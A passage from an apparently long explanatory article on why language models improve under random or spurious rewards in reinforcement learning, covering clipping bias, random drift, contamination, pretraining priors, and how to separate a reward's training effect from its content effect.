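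Peter Chen's team found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on past AIME problems, which are harder than its usual training set. Over 20 passes through the problems, its score fluctuated with little improvement. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama, made steady early gains on the same kind of problem. The unclipped runs had improved as entropy rose, so a fall in entropy is neither sufficient nor necessary for a gain.

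Experiments without random rewards also show no simple relationship between entropy and accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several algorithms for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards at two model sizes. One, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 71.0 percent on MATH-500 with the larger model, compared with 77.2 percent for the best algorithm. Algorithms that preserved more entropy did not consistently score higher, and no ranking of the algorithms held across both model sizes and all accuracy measures.

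### Reward misalignment

If neither clipping nor entropy accounts for the gains, something else must determine which models benefit. Peter Chen's team proposes that it is a model's existing accuracy. Their reward-misalignment model measures how much of the signal that should have gone to correct responses is lost when a coin flip, rather than a checker, determines the reward.

Take a group of 16 responses, of which 12 are correct. An accurate checker gives the correct ones a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.75. Each correct response is 0.25 above the average, and together they receive a signal of 12 × 0.25 = 3. (The model leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

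Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each response gets a reward of 1 or 0, and seven of the 12 correct responses and one of the four wrong ones get a 1. The average reward is 0.5, so the correct responses together receive a signal of 7 − 12 × 0.5 = +1. If instead five correct and three wrong responses get a 1, the correct ones receive −1. Over all possible tosses, their average signal is zero, which is 3 less than they receive from the checker.

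With n correct responses in a group of G, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G and its variance is n(G − n)/(4G). For 12 correct responses out of 16, the variance is 0.75. The table gives the results for other levels of accuracy, with standard deviation instead of variance.

| Correct responses out of 16 | Ideal signal | Expected loss | Expected net signal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
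| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

The last column fits part of what the researchers observed. Scores fluctuated most in models that started near 50 percent, and the curves became smoother as accuracy approached 70 percent. When a model is right most of the time, the coin flips have less effect on whether wrong answers are favoured over right ones, or the reverse.

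These formulas do not explain why accuracy should go up. The expected loss is smaller for a stronger model only because it has less signal to lose, and the expected net signal is zero at every level of accuracy. The formulas are also symmetrical. A model with four correct responses out of 16 has the same expected loss and variance as one with 12, so by these formulas the weaker model should be as stable as the stronger one.

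To break the symmetry, the paper distinguishes two errors: rewarding a wrong response and failing to reward a correct one. It proves that when most responses are correct, more of the expected loss comes from groups in which missed correct responses outnumber rewarded wrong ones. This is largely because there are few wrong responses to reward. With 12 correct responses and four wrong ones, rewarded wrong responses outnumber missed correct ones in only about 1 percent of groups. In the paper's measure of loss, each rewarded wrong response adds 0.75 and each missed correct one adds 0.25. On average, two wrong responses are rewarded and six correct ones are missed, so each type of error contributes 1.5, and this gives correct answers no advantage.

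The model is therefore better read as explaining stability than improvement. The observation behind it, that stronger models are more likely to gain, may still be right. The distilled Llama model improved more under random rewards than the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did. But accuracy can't be the only factor, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that two versions of a model gained by different amounts from the same responses and random rewards.

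### Random drift

Updates that average to zero still move a model away from where it started, because each one begins where the last ended. After n independent steps of equal length in random directions, the typical distance from the start is √n steps, so 2,400 updates would carry a model about 49 steps away. Real updates are not fully independent, but the principle holds. A run can drift towards or away from a habit that helps with mathematics, depending on the coin tosses.

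Gains from random rewards can differ greatly between runs. Mao and colleagues trained one version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards 16 times, using a different random seed each time, and tested it on synthetic arithmetic problems, where it started at 13.5 percent. When it trained on responses that a slightly earlier version had written, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run finished at 80.0 percent. A study that used only that seed would have reported one of the largest random-reward gains on record. That run accounted for 66.5 of the roughly 72 points gained across all 16 runs, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average.

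When the model trained on its own responses, however, the average gain was 13.7 points, and the best run reached 57.0 percent. Without that run, the average would still have been nearly 12 points. Drift equally likely to raise or lower the score would probably not produce such an average, though a score that starts at 13.5 percent has much more room to rise than to fall.

Changes that average to zero can also alter average performance, because equal increases and decreases can affect a score by different amounts. Suppose a problem has two steps and the model gets each right 50 percent of the time, so it solves 25 percent of attempts. Training then either raises both probabilities to 70 percent or lowers both to 30 percent, with equal chances. The success rate becomes 49 or 9 percent, which averages 29. Average skill at each step is unchanged, but the average score has risen by four points.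 If the model could instead solve the problem in either of two ways, the same changes would lower the average from 75 to 71 percent. The zero-average argument therefore makes a flat average curve the default expectation under random rewards, but doesn't guarantee one.

Oertell and colleagues saw such flat curves with RLoo and REBEL. Peter Chen's team notes that the settings made large movements less likely. Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth that of Shao and colleagues' runs, along with smaller batches, different problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. But these settings don't explain why GRPO changed the model considerably in the same study.

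In their toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO leaned towards whichever choice was likelier at the start, which also suggests that drift isn't the only cause of the change. GRPO's two main shortcuts are clipping and dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages still add up to zero after the division, so if both choices draw their rewards from the same distribution, dividing can't favour either one. The lean therefore probably comes from clipping. Because neither pretraining nor the quality of the answers plays any part in the toy problem, the result is good evidence that clipping bias exists, but it doesn't test whether the bias improves a model's mathematics.

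### What the dispute changes

The researchers agree that the average unclipped update is zero to first order, that clipping tends to concentrate a model's output under random rewards, and that the result depends heavily on the starting model. They disagree about whether clipping causes the gains in accuracy and whether unclipped runs improve reliably or only by chance. Repeating the clipped and unclipped runs with both groups' prompts, the same number of updates and many more seeds would test this directly.

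The case for control runs in safety training does not depend on that test, because each of the disputed mechanisms would change a model's behaviour even when the reward carries no information. If clipping bias is the cause, GRPO pushes a model towards its common responses, which may include refusals. If drift is the cause, a model may become more or less cautious by chance. In either case, training could raise the refusal rate even if the reward did not distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

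If clipping were the only cause of gains from random rewards, a developer could prevent them by making a single update per batch and wouldn't need a control run. But the distilled Llama model gained 11 points without clipping, which suggests that this shortcut is unsafe. Clipping may still be part of the cause, so a control run with random rewards should keep the original run's clipping limits and number of updates per batch.

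## What the model brings from pretraining

Random rewards raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, although Shao and colleagues trained both models with the same algorithm on the same problems. Clipping and random drift operate in any model, so neither alone can explain the difference. The difference must depend on what the models learned in pretraining. Some researchers think Qwen had memorised the test answers, while others think it was already good at this type of problem.

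### Contamination

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for contamination by giving models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, and its continuations contained the correct answer to 53.6 percent of the problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", then reproduced the rest of the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and solved it. The model could hardly have guessed that wording, so it had almost certainly seen the problem before.

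Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 20 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025 or from LiveMathBench, another recent collection. This matches the results of random-reward training, which helped much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

To rule out contamination, the same researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of a chosen length from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced marginal gains at most, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. They conclude that spurious rewards work on Qwen mainly because of contamination rather than the model's general mathematical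 ability.

The experiment does not support so firm a conclusion, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. The model so rarely gets answers such as 8586.00036544592 exactly right that the researchers had to replace the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a score for closeness. Random rewards may have failed here because the model had no successful habit for them to amplify. They would also be expected to fail for this reason if general ability caused the gains on MATH-500. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a task that is new to the model but that it can already do.

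An unfavourable prompt, rather than memory, may also explain part of the gain on MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* traces the low starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Training mostly raised the score to the level the model had already reached without the template.

### Tracing the memorised answers

Qwen2.5-Math-7B missed about half of the answers before training, which is odd if it had memorised them. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, propose that training on spurious rewards switches the model from working out an answer to retrieving one. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, during 150 steps of training on incorrect labels. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the full text, including the questions. In Llama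 and OLMo, both rose. Qwen had thus become better at predicting the answers while getting worse at predicting the text around them.

Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. They ran the original model, replaced the internal values at one layer with those from the trained model, and checked whether the correct answers returned. Replacing values in the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research identified as a store of factual knowledge, restored more accuracy than replacing those in the attention heads. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to its result. Llama showed no such pattern. The researchers also report that scaling particular neurons in this circuit up or down strengthens or weakens the effect of contamination.

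This is good evidence of a retrieval mechanism in Qwen, but it doesn't show how much of the gain the mechanism explains. The study counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which would include questions the model had learned to solve or to answer in a readable format. The perplexity measurements also come from training on incorrect labels, which carry some information, rather than on random rewards. Yan and colleagues also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, where the model showed no sign of memorisation. They suggest that training had changed the format of the answers or drawn out an existing ability, because much the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

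### Gains without memorised answers

*Mirage or Method?* provides the missing test by using tasks that are new to a model but within its abilities. It measures the fit between a model and a task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Some of its tasks come from KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed signs of having memorised KOR-Bench's Operation and Counterfactual sections, yet both had high pass@k on them.

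The researchers trained each model with a variant of GRPO, on mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and on synthetic puzzles for the logic tests. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Model and test | Fit | Signs of contamination | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | yes | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | no | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
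| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | no | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, Logic | weak | no | 8.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | no | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | strong | no | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, Logic | weak | no | 28.8 | 23.6 | 34.4 |

Qwen gained more from random rewards on Operation than on MATH-500, so a gain does not require memorised answers. With random rewards, Llama got worse at mathematics but gained 8.8 points on Operation. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on the combination of model and task, not on the model alone. Correct rewards helped in every row, including those where the fit between model and task was weak.

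However, fit is an imperfect guide to whether random rewards help. On a set of logic puzzles that the paper classes as a weak fit for Qwen, random rewards raised the score from 1.5 to 10.2 percent. On BBH, another weak-fit test, Qwen started at 45.2 percent, well above its starting score on Operation, and fell to 32.7. A model's starting score on a single attempt is evidently a poor predictor of the effect. The table gives only one score per combination, and the spread between seeds in other experiments suggests that the roughly nine-point gain on the logic puzzles could be luck.

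The starting model also seems to matter when rewards are only partly wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of these, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9 percent on MATH-500 after training with clean rewards, and still scored 72.0 percent when the rewards were reversed for 40 percent of the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

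### The same responses and the same coin tosses

Qwen and Llama differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which property of the prior matters. Mao and colleagues compared two saved versions (checkpoints) of the same model, OLMo-2-1124-7B. The earlier one comes from the end of main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens, about 0.1 percent of the total, from the start of mid-training. In this phase, developers continue pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text.

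The researchers generated new arithmetic word problems from templates, so the model could not have memorised their answers. One problem is to find Victor's change from $84 after he buys three pages at $8 each. Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 problems, and coin tosses determined the rewards. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, and repeated the procedure 16 times. Within each repetition, the two checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same rewards. The table gives scores in percent and average gains in percentage points.

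| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set. The reward-misalignment model can't explain this difference, because it depends on how many correct responses receive rewards, and that number was the same for both checkpoints. Clipping can't explain it either, because these updates used none. Something about the model being trained must also affect how much it gains from a given set of rewards.

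The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, though. Only one of the six statistical tests that Mao and colleagues had planned remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. It showed that, with the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint's score moved up or down by an average of 13.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the earlier checkpoint. With those same responses, the earlier checkpoint had the better result in nine of the 16 pairs. So the experiment shows fairly clearly that the later checkpoint is easier to change, but less clearly that it is more likely to improve.

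Even the starting scores depend on how the scoring program finds an answer. The earlier checkpoint often answers a problem and then continues with one it has invented, so the program may take its answer from the invented problem. When the researchers scored only the text before any new question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5 percent and the later one at 14.5. After training, the earlier checkpoint averaged 28.8 or 21.2 percent, depending on whose responses it had learned from, while the later one rose to 38.4 or 39.3. The later checkpoint gained more under both scoring rules, but it was not necessarily better at arithmetic to begin with.

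### What the prompt draws out

The prior contains many habits, and the prompt determines which of them appear in the responses that training can reinforce. Mao and colleagues tested this by changing the training prompts while keeping the rewards random. They started from a checkpoint at the end of mid-training, which solved 20.5 percent of the test problems before the random-reward training. Some runs used ordinary problems. Others used problems with their words shuffled, unrelated questions from MMLU (a general-knowledge test), or random tokens in place of the problem. All these prompts kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. In the remaining runs, the whole prompt consisted of random tokens.

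| Training prompt | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Runs gaining over 10 points | Runs ending at 5 percent or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Shuffled problems | 16 | 15.6 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

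Some runs made large gains with no meaningful mathematics problems in their training data. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so these gains must have come from what the instruction elicited from the model. When the researchers also removed the instruction, no run's score rose or fell by more than ten points.

The instruction made scores more likely to change, but not more likely to improve. With the instruction and random tokens, 16 of the 32 runs moved by more than ten points, and 12 of those got worse. The average run ended three points below its start. Ordinary arithmetic problems lowered scores even more, with nearly half the runs ending at 5 percent or less.

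The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the instruction, because the fully random prompts also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer". Qwen2.5-7B, which started at about 44 percent, showed a similar contrast. With the instruction, its eight runs ended between 0 and 91.5 percent, while without it they all ended between 43 and 51 percent. Llama-3.1-8B got worse on average in both conditions, although one run with the instruction rose from 25.5 to 64.0 percent.

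### Three stages of pretraining

Mao and colleagues trained 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 to find out when a model starts to respond to rewards. Of these, 25 came from main pretraining and 12 from mid-training. They trained each checkpoint four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. The random runs also used a small extra penalty, so the reward was not quite the only difference. Mao and colleagues describe three stages, which the following checkpoints illustrate.

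| Stage | Pretraining so far | Before, percent | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 |

A dormant model cannot yet do the task often enough for any reward to help. A receptive model can improve greatly, but only if the reward identifies the right answers. A model at the autodidactic stage can improve greatly even with random rewards.

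Further pretraining did not make OLMo-2 steadily more responsive to random rewards, and the results were less reliable than the name of the last stage suggests. At the checkpoint in the table, four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, and the other four ended between 2.5 and 17.5 percent. After another 8 billion tokens of mid-training, random-reward runs lost 11.8 points on average. The average gain exceeded ten points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, and at four of them the average run ended below its starting score.

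Many gains also disappeared before training ended. Of the 96 random-reward runs that started from mid-training checkpoints, 35 reached 50 percent on at least one regular test, but only 15 were still at or above 50 percent after the last step. None of the 200 random-reward runs from earlier checkpoints finished that high. All 15 would have scored below 50 percent under a stricter rule that also required the requested answer format, and 11 would have scored zero. Random rewards had made correct numbers more common in these 15 runs while often leaving the format wrong.

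The scan also shows that a model's current score doesn't always show how much it could learn. OLMo-2 solved 3.5 percent of the problems both after 462 billion tokens and after 839 billion. Four runs with correct rewards from the first checkpoint reached at most 8.5 percent, while four from the second ended between 16.5 and 55.0 percent. Between the two checkpoints, the model had developed something useful for learning arithmetic that did not affect its answers.

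The timing of the stages depends on the task and the model. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards could already raise OLMo-2 to 97.5 percent on a task that required looking up and combining invented facts. In the newer OLMo-3-7B, large gains from random rewards appeared only late in mid-training, and the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never got beyond the receptive stage.

Mid-training exposed OLMo-2 to many problems similar to the test questions, including the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. This may explain why random rewards began to work at that stage. The model could have learned the procedure for solving the test problems, which would not be contamination in the sense of stored answers, because those problems were new. Mid-training also changed the rest of the data mixture and the learning rate, so the scan can't show which change mattered.

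### Changing the prior directly

Clay and colleagues came closer to isolating the prior by changing the probability of one behaviour in an otherwise similar model. In their main task, Qwen3-8B never produced the target film quotation, even after training with an all-or-nothing reward. They then fine-tuned the original model on a set of quotations in which one example in five was the target, which raised its probability from zero to 42.8 percent. The same reinforcement learning then raised it to 100 percent. Qwen2-7B normally learned the quotation almost perfectly, but after they suppressed the quotation in that model, the same training left its rate at zero. The reward was the same in all these runs, so whether training worked depended on what the model could already write.

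The pattern was similar on the competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had barely learned with an all-or-nothing reward. After fine-tuning raised the model's success rate to 26.6 percent, training with the same reward raised it to 85.9 percent. When the researchers suppressed the correct answer, the model never produced it, even when it received credit for intermediate steps, although it learned to earn some of that credit. Suppression is crude and may have damaged more than the one answer, so the experiments that raised a behaviour's probability are stronger evidence.

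A high starting probability does not guarantee a good result when rewards are random. Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 percent, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions declined only slightly. When they trained on 10,000 prompts on mixed subjects, all these abilities collapsed.

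They argue that training on the narrow set did damage because it made the model more certain of the responses it already favoured, which helps an accurate model and harms an inaccurate one. This fits the Qwen results better than those of OLMo 3, which started at 86 percent. OLMo 3 may have been much less accurate on the training prompts than on GSM8K, or random drift may have disrupted a behaviour that had been helping it.

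### A general rule and its limits

Most of this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can bring out a behaviour only if the starting model already produces it in response to the training prompts, or produces something that earns partial credit towards it. An informative reward can then select the intended behaviour over others. A random reward can make that behaviour either more common or rarer, depending on the seed, even with the same starting model.

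The rule is about what training needs and does not predict what training will achieve. A score on one attempt is a poor measure of the prior because it can miss abilities that appear only over several attempts, in another format or after further training. Pass@k is a better measure, but it also has exceptions.

The experiments also used fairly small models, mostly on mathematics and puzzles with answers that a program can check, so researchers would have to measure the strength of a model's prior for safe behaviour separately. Developers cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for its successor, since even 5 billion more tokens of pretraining changed how OLMo-2 responded to the same rewards.

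## What it means to credit a reward with a behaviour

A developer trains a model with a new reward, the model's behaviour improves, and the developer concludes that the reward caused the improvement. This conclusion can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Training changed the behaviour | The model before and after training, tested in the same way |
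| The reward's content changed it | The real reward against a reward without content, in otherwise identical training |
| This reward did better than another | Two candidate rewards, in otherwise identical training |
| The model now pursues what earned the reward | New situations in which pursuing it and repeating a trained habit lead to different behaviour |

Even the claim that training changed the behaviour is easy to get wrong, because a score also depends on the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one prompted with a few worked examples or a request to reason step by step, neither of which requires further training.

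The coin-toss runs show that training can produce a real change without the reward's content being responsible. Even when the content does matter, the reward may be no better than the alternatives. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the ground-truth run finished 7.7 points ahead of the random run but only 2.0 points ahead of the majority-vote run. On a 500-question test, two points is ten questions. The standard error of such a difference is about 2.6 points if the two results are independent, and somewhat less if both models tend to miss the same questions. One pair of runs therefore can't show that rewarding correct answers trains a model better than rewarding agreement with its own majority vote.

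A reward can also outperform another even if it carries no information. After 300 steps, the random reward was 7.6 points ahead of the format reward, so a developer who had compared only those two would have concluded that the random reward was the better design.

Finally, a reward can outperform every alternative without giving the model a goal. Training with ground-truth rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics, but the model may have acquired better habits of calculation without aiming at correct answers, let alone at reward.

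### The training effect and the content effect

The first two claims in the table correspond to differences between scores. Let S₀ be the score of the starting model, S_N its average score after training with a reward that has no content, and S_R its average score after the same training with the real reward. Then

training effect = S_N − S₀

content effect = S_R − S_N

The training effect and the content effect add up to the total gain, S_R − S₀. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training, 70.8 percent after training with random rewards, and 78.5 percent after training with ground-truth rewards. The training effect was 21.4 points and the content effect 7.7, for the total of 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues report for ground truth. Both effects are defined using average scores over all the runs that different random seeds could produce, so a single run with each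 reward gives only a rough estimate.

Either effect can be negative. The format reward's content effect was +6.4 points at step 150 and −7.6 at step 300. Mao and colleagues' proof does not rule out a negative content effect for correct rewards. They write that it shows correct rewards bring at least as large an average gain as random ones, but the inequality they prove compares random rewards with the best training procedure that never uses a checker, and training with correct rewards uses one. Correct rewards did better in nearly all the experiments described so far, but that is an empirical finding.

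### Why 7.7 points is not the reward's share

Dividing 7.7 by 29.1 would give the reward 26 percent of the credit, but the same calculation gives very different answers in other cases, including some with the same reward and the same model.

| Comparison | Training effect | Content effect | Content effect as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500, step 300 | 21.4 | 7.7 | 26% |
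| The same runs at step 150 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 46% |
| Step 300, measured from a starting score of 64.3 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 33% |
| OLMo-2, end of main pretraining, arithmetic | 4.3 | 75.2 | 95% |
| OLMo-2, 5 billion tokens later, arithmetic | 26.8 | 59.1 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | −5.7 | 11.8 | 193% |

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu prefer the starting score of 64.3. Switching to it doubles the content effect's share without changing the effect itself, because the share depends on how well somebody prompted the untrained model. The OLMo-2 rows come from Mao and colleagues' checkpoints, which were trained with the same reward for correct answers and differ only in their starting model. The Llama figures, from *Mirage or Method?*, give a share above 100 percent because noise made the model worse, and the content effect includes making up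 that loss.

The time of measurement matters because the two runs improved at different speeds. Between steps 150 and 300, the ground-truth run rose from 78.2 to 78.5 percent, while the random run rose from 65.0 to 70.8. The content effect therefore shrank from 13.2 points to 7.7. Part of the benefit of correct answers was that the model improved faster, and a comparison at the end of training leaves most of that out.

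That flat stretch in the ground-truth run also suggests a ceiling. If this kind of training can raise this model to at most about 79 percent on this test, and noise already brings it to 70.8, then no reward can have a content effect much above eight points. A harder test leaves more room, which may partly explain ground truth's clear lead on AIME 2025.

Another difficulty would remain whatever test or stopping point was chosen. An experiment with two factors, here updating the model and giving the reward content, normally has four arms. The calculation leaves out the arm with content but no updates, in which a checker scores every response but the optimizer never changes a parameter, so the score stays at 49.4. Content alone therefore adds nothing, updates alone add 21.4 points, and the remaining 7.7 points are what statisticians call an interaction, an effect that appears only when both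 factors are present. Crediting those points to the content alone is a convention, because they depended just as much on the optimizer and the pretraining prior.

Adding the two effects is also misleading because the ground-truth run lacks some of the updates that occurred in the random run. If the model already solves a problem 95 percent of the time, and an accurate checker grades 16 responses per group, all 16 are correct in about 44 percent of groups. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so they contribute no update. When a fair coin assigns the rewards, practically every group contributes one. Making the reward depend on correctness therefore replaces some of the random updates and removes others, and the process that produced 21.4 points in the random run may have produced much less in the ground-truth run.

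At step 150, the two models used different methods on at least 173 of the 500 problems, since the random-reward model used code on 410 and the ground-truth model on 237. The random-reward model solved 325 problems and the ground-truth model solved 391. Given these totals, the ground-truth model could have solved every problem the other one solved plus 66 more, or it could have solved 175 that the other missed and missed 109 that the other solved. The content effect is 13.2 points in both cases, but the reward's content changed the outcome on 66 problems in the first case and 284 in the second.

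### When either cause would have been enough

The content may have done a lot even when the content effect is small, as an example from medicine shows. Suppose a throat infection clears up by itself within ten days, and an antibiotic clears it in three. If a trial examines patients only on day ten, everyone will be well, whether or not they took the drug. The drug was not needed for recovery by day ten. But in the patients who took it, the drug killed the bacteria, and a swab on day four would have shown the difference.

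Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one cause was sufficient for it. In the medical example, one sufficient cause acted before the other could, which they usually treat separately as pre-emption. A cause that produces an outcome is normally also necessary for it, but in both kinds of case the outcome would have happened without that cause. A control run with random rewards tests whether the real reward was necessary. If noise is enough to raise a model's score, the real reward was not necessary for a rise of that size, but it may still have produced the rise in the run that used it.

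The record of how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved its problems helps test whether the ground-truth run improved only through the process at work in the random run. If it had, its use of code should have climbed and stayed high, but it climbed and then fell. By step 150 of the ground-truth run, the model answered 263 problems in words and got 82 percent of them right, up from 28 percent of those it answered in words before training. Those are different sets of problems, because the model changed method on many of them. On the 103 problems it answered in words both times, its accuracy rose from 28.2 to 88.3 percent. The random run shows a similar improvement, from 45.5 to 93.9 percent, but on only 33 problems, which had been easier for the model to begin with. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to have improved the model's reasoning in words considerably more than random rewards did, though some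 of that improvement was probably on problems that the random-reward model also solved, by writing code.

The early rise in code is harder to attribute. Code answers were correct about twice as often as answers in words, so a checker would reward them more often. If Shao and colleagues are right about clipping, the optimizer would also have made code answers more frequent because they were already common. Both causes would increase the use of code in the first few steps, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

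None of this lets a developer assume that the reward's content produced the behaviour. The content could have had an unseen effect, but that possibility is not evidence that it did. If a control run matches the real one in final score, speed and methods, there is nothing left for the content to explain. The right measure also depends on why the developer is asking. A developer deciding whether to pay for a better checker needs to know what would have happened without it, so the content effect is the right quantity for that decision, whichever route the model took.

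### Why a coin toss carries no information about correctness

All of this assumes that a random reward has no content, but information about the right answers can leak into a long training run in many ways. Mao and colleagues prove a theorem that makes explicit the conditions under which the assumption holds.

At step t, let H_t be the history of the run so far, including the model's current parameters. Let X_t be the prompt, A_t the response, R_t the reward, and C_t the verdict that a checker would give on the response. Suppose the reward is 1 with some fixed probability p and otherwise 0, drawn independently of the prompt, the response and the history. Then

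I(R_t; C_t | H_t, X_t) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For someone who already knew the prompt and the whole history, seeing the reward would not help them guess whether the response was correct, even if the coin that decides the reward is biased.

This part follows almost immediately from independence. The stronger part of the theorem is that if nothing in training depends on the checker, replacing it with any other checker doesn't change the probability of any possible course of training.

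The proof compares two imaginary runs. For the earlier example of 17 × 6, one run's checker accepts 102 as the right answer and the other's accepts 96. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same sequence of random draws, so both models receive the same first prompt, write the same responses, get the same coin tosses and undergo the same update. They are therefore still identical at the second step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The final parameters are the same, so they can't contain anything learned from the checker about whether 102 or 96 is right.

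The checker in this proof could test for any property, including whether a response is harmful. A coin toss therefore has no content with respect to safety either, which makes it a suitable reference point for measuring content effects in general. The other spurious rewards are unsuitable because, as Mao and colleagues point out, a reward for wrong answers depends on the checker's output and a format reward depends on the response.

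The theorem's conditions allow researchers to record accuracy during a random-reward run only if the record affects nothing else. The conditions also rule out stopping the run when accuracy peaks, dropping prompts that the model always gets right, or changing the learning rate after a bad evaluation. Even measuring accuracy can interfere if the evaluation uses random numbers that the training run would otherwise have drawn. The theorem also takes the starting model and the settings as given. If someone chose them by looking at labelled results, information from those labels is already in the experiment.

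The most common violation is probably choosing which run to report. Mao and colleagues show that picking one of N finished runs can add at most log₂ N bits of information about the checker, which is three bits for eight runs. Even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. When the later OLMo-2 checkpoint learned from the earlier one's responses, choosing the best of the 16 runs would have added at most four bits and raised the reported score from an average of 18.0 percent to 80.0 percent.

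The model can still learn something if the theorem holds. A mathematical problem already determines its answer, so a model lacks only the ability to work the answer out, and updates can improve that ability without outside information about which answers are right. The theorem also does not restrict the direction of the average update, so it is compatible with a clipping bias towards common responses.

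Behaviour can also shift on average when the average update is zero, as in the earlier example of the two-step problem. For a smooth measure of behaviour f, Mao and colleagues give the expected change after one small step as approximately

(η² / 2) · tr(∇²f · C)

Here η is the learning rate, C describes the size and direction of the random variation in the updates, and ∇²f describes the curvature of f. The trace, tr, adds up their combined effect over all directions. The result can be positive or negative. Since C depends on which responses the model writes, the result also depends on the prior and the prompts. The formula treats updates as plain gradient steps, which real optimizers modify, so it shows how a training effect is possible but does not predict its size.

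### Whether the model pursues what earned the reward

A content effect shows that the information in a reward changed the model's behaviour. Many people go further and describe the trained model as wanting the reward or trying to maximise it. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this does not follow from how training works.

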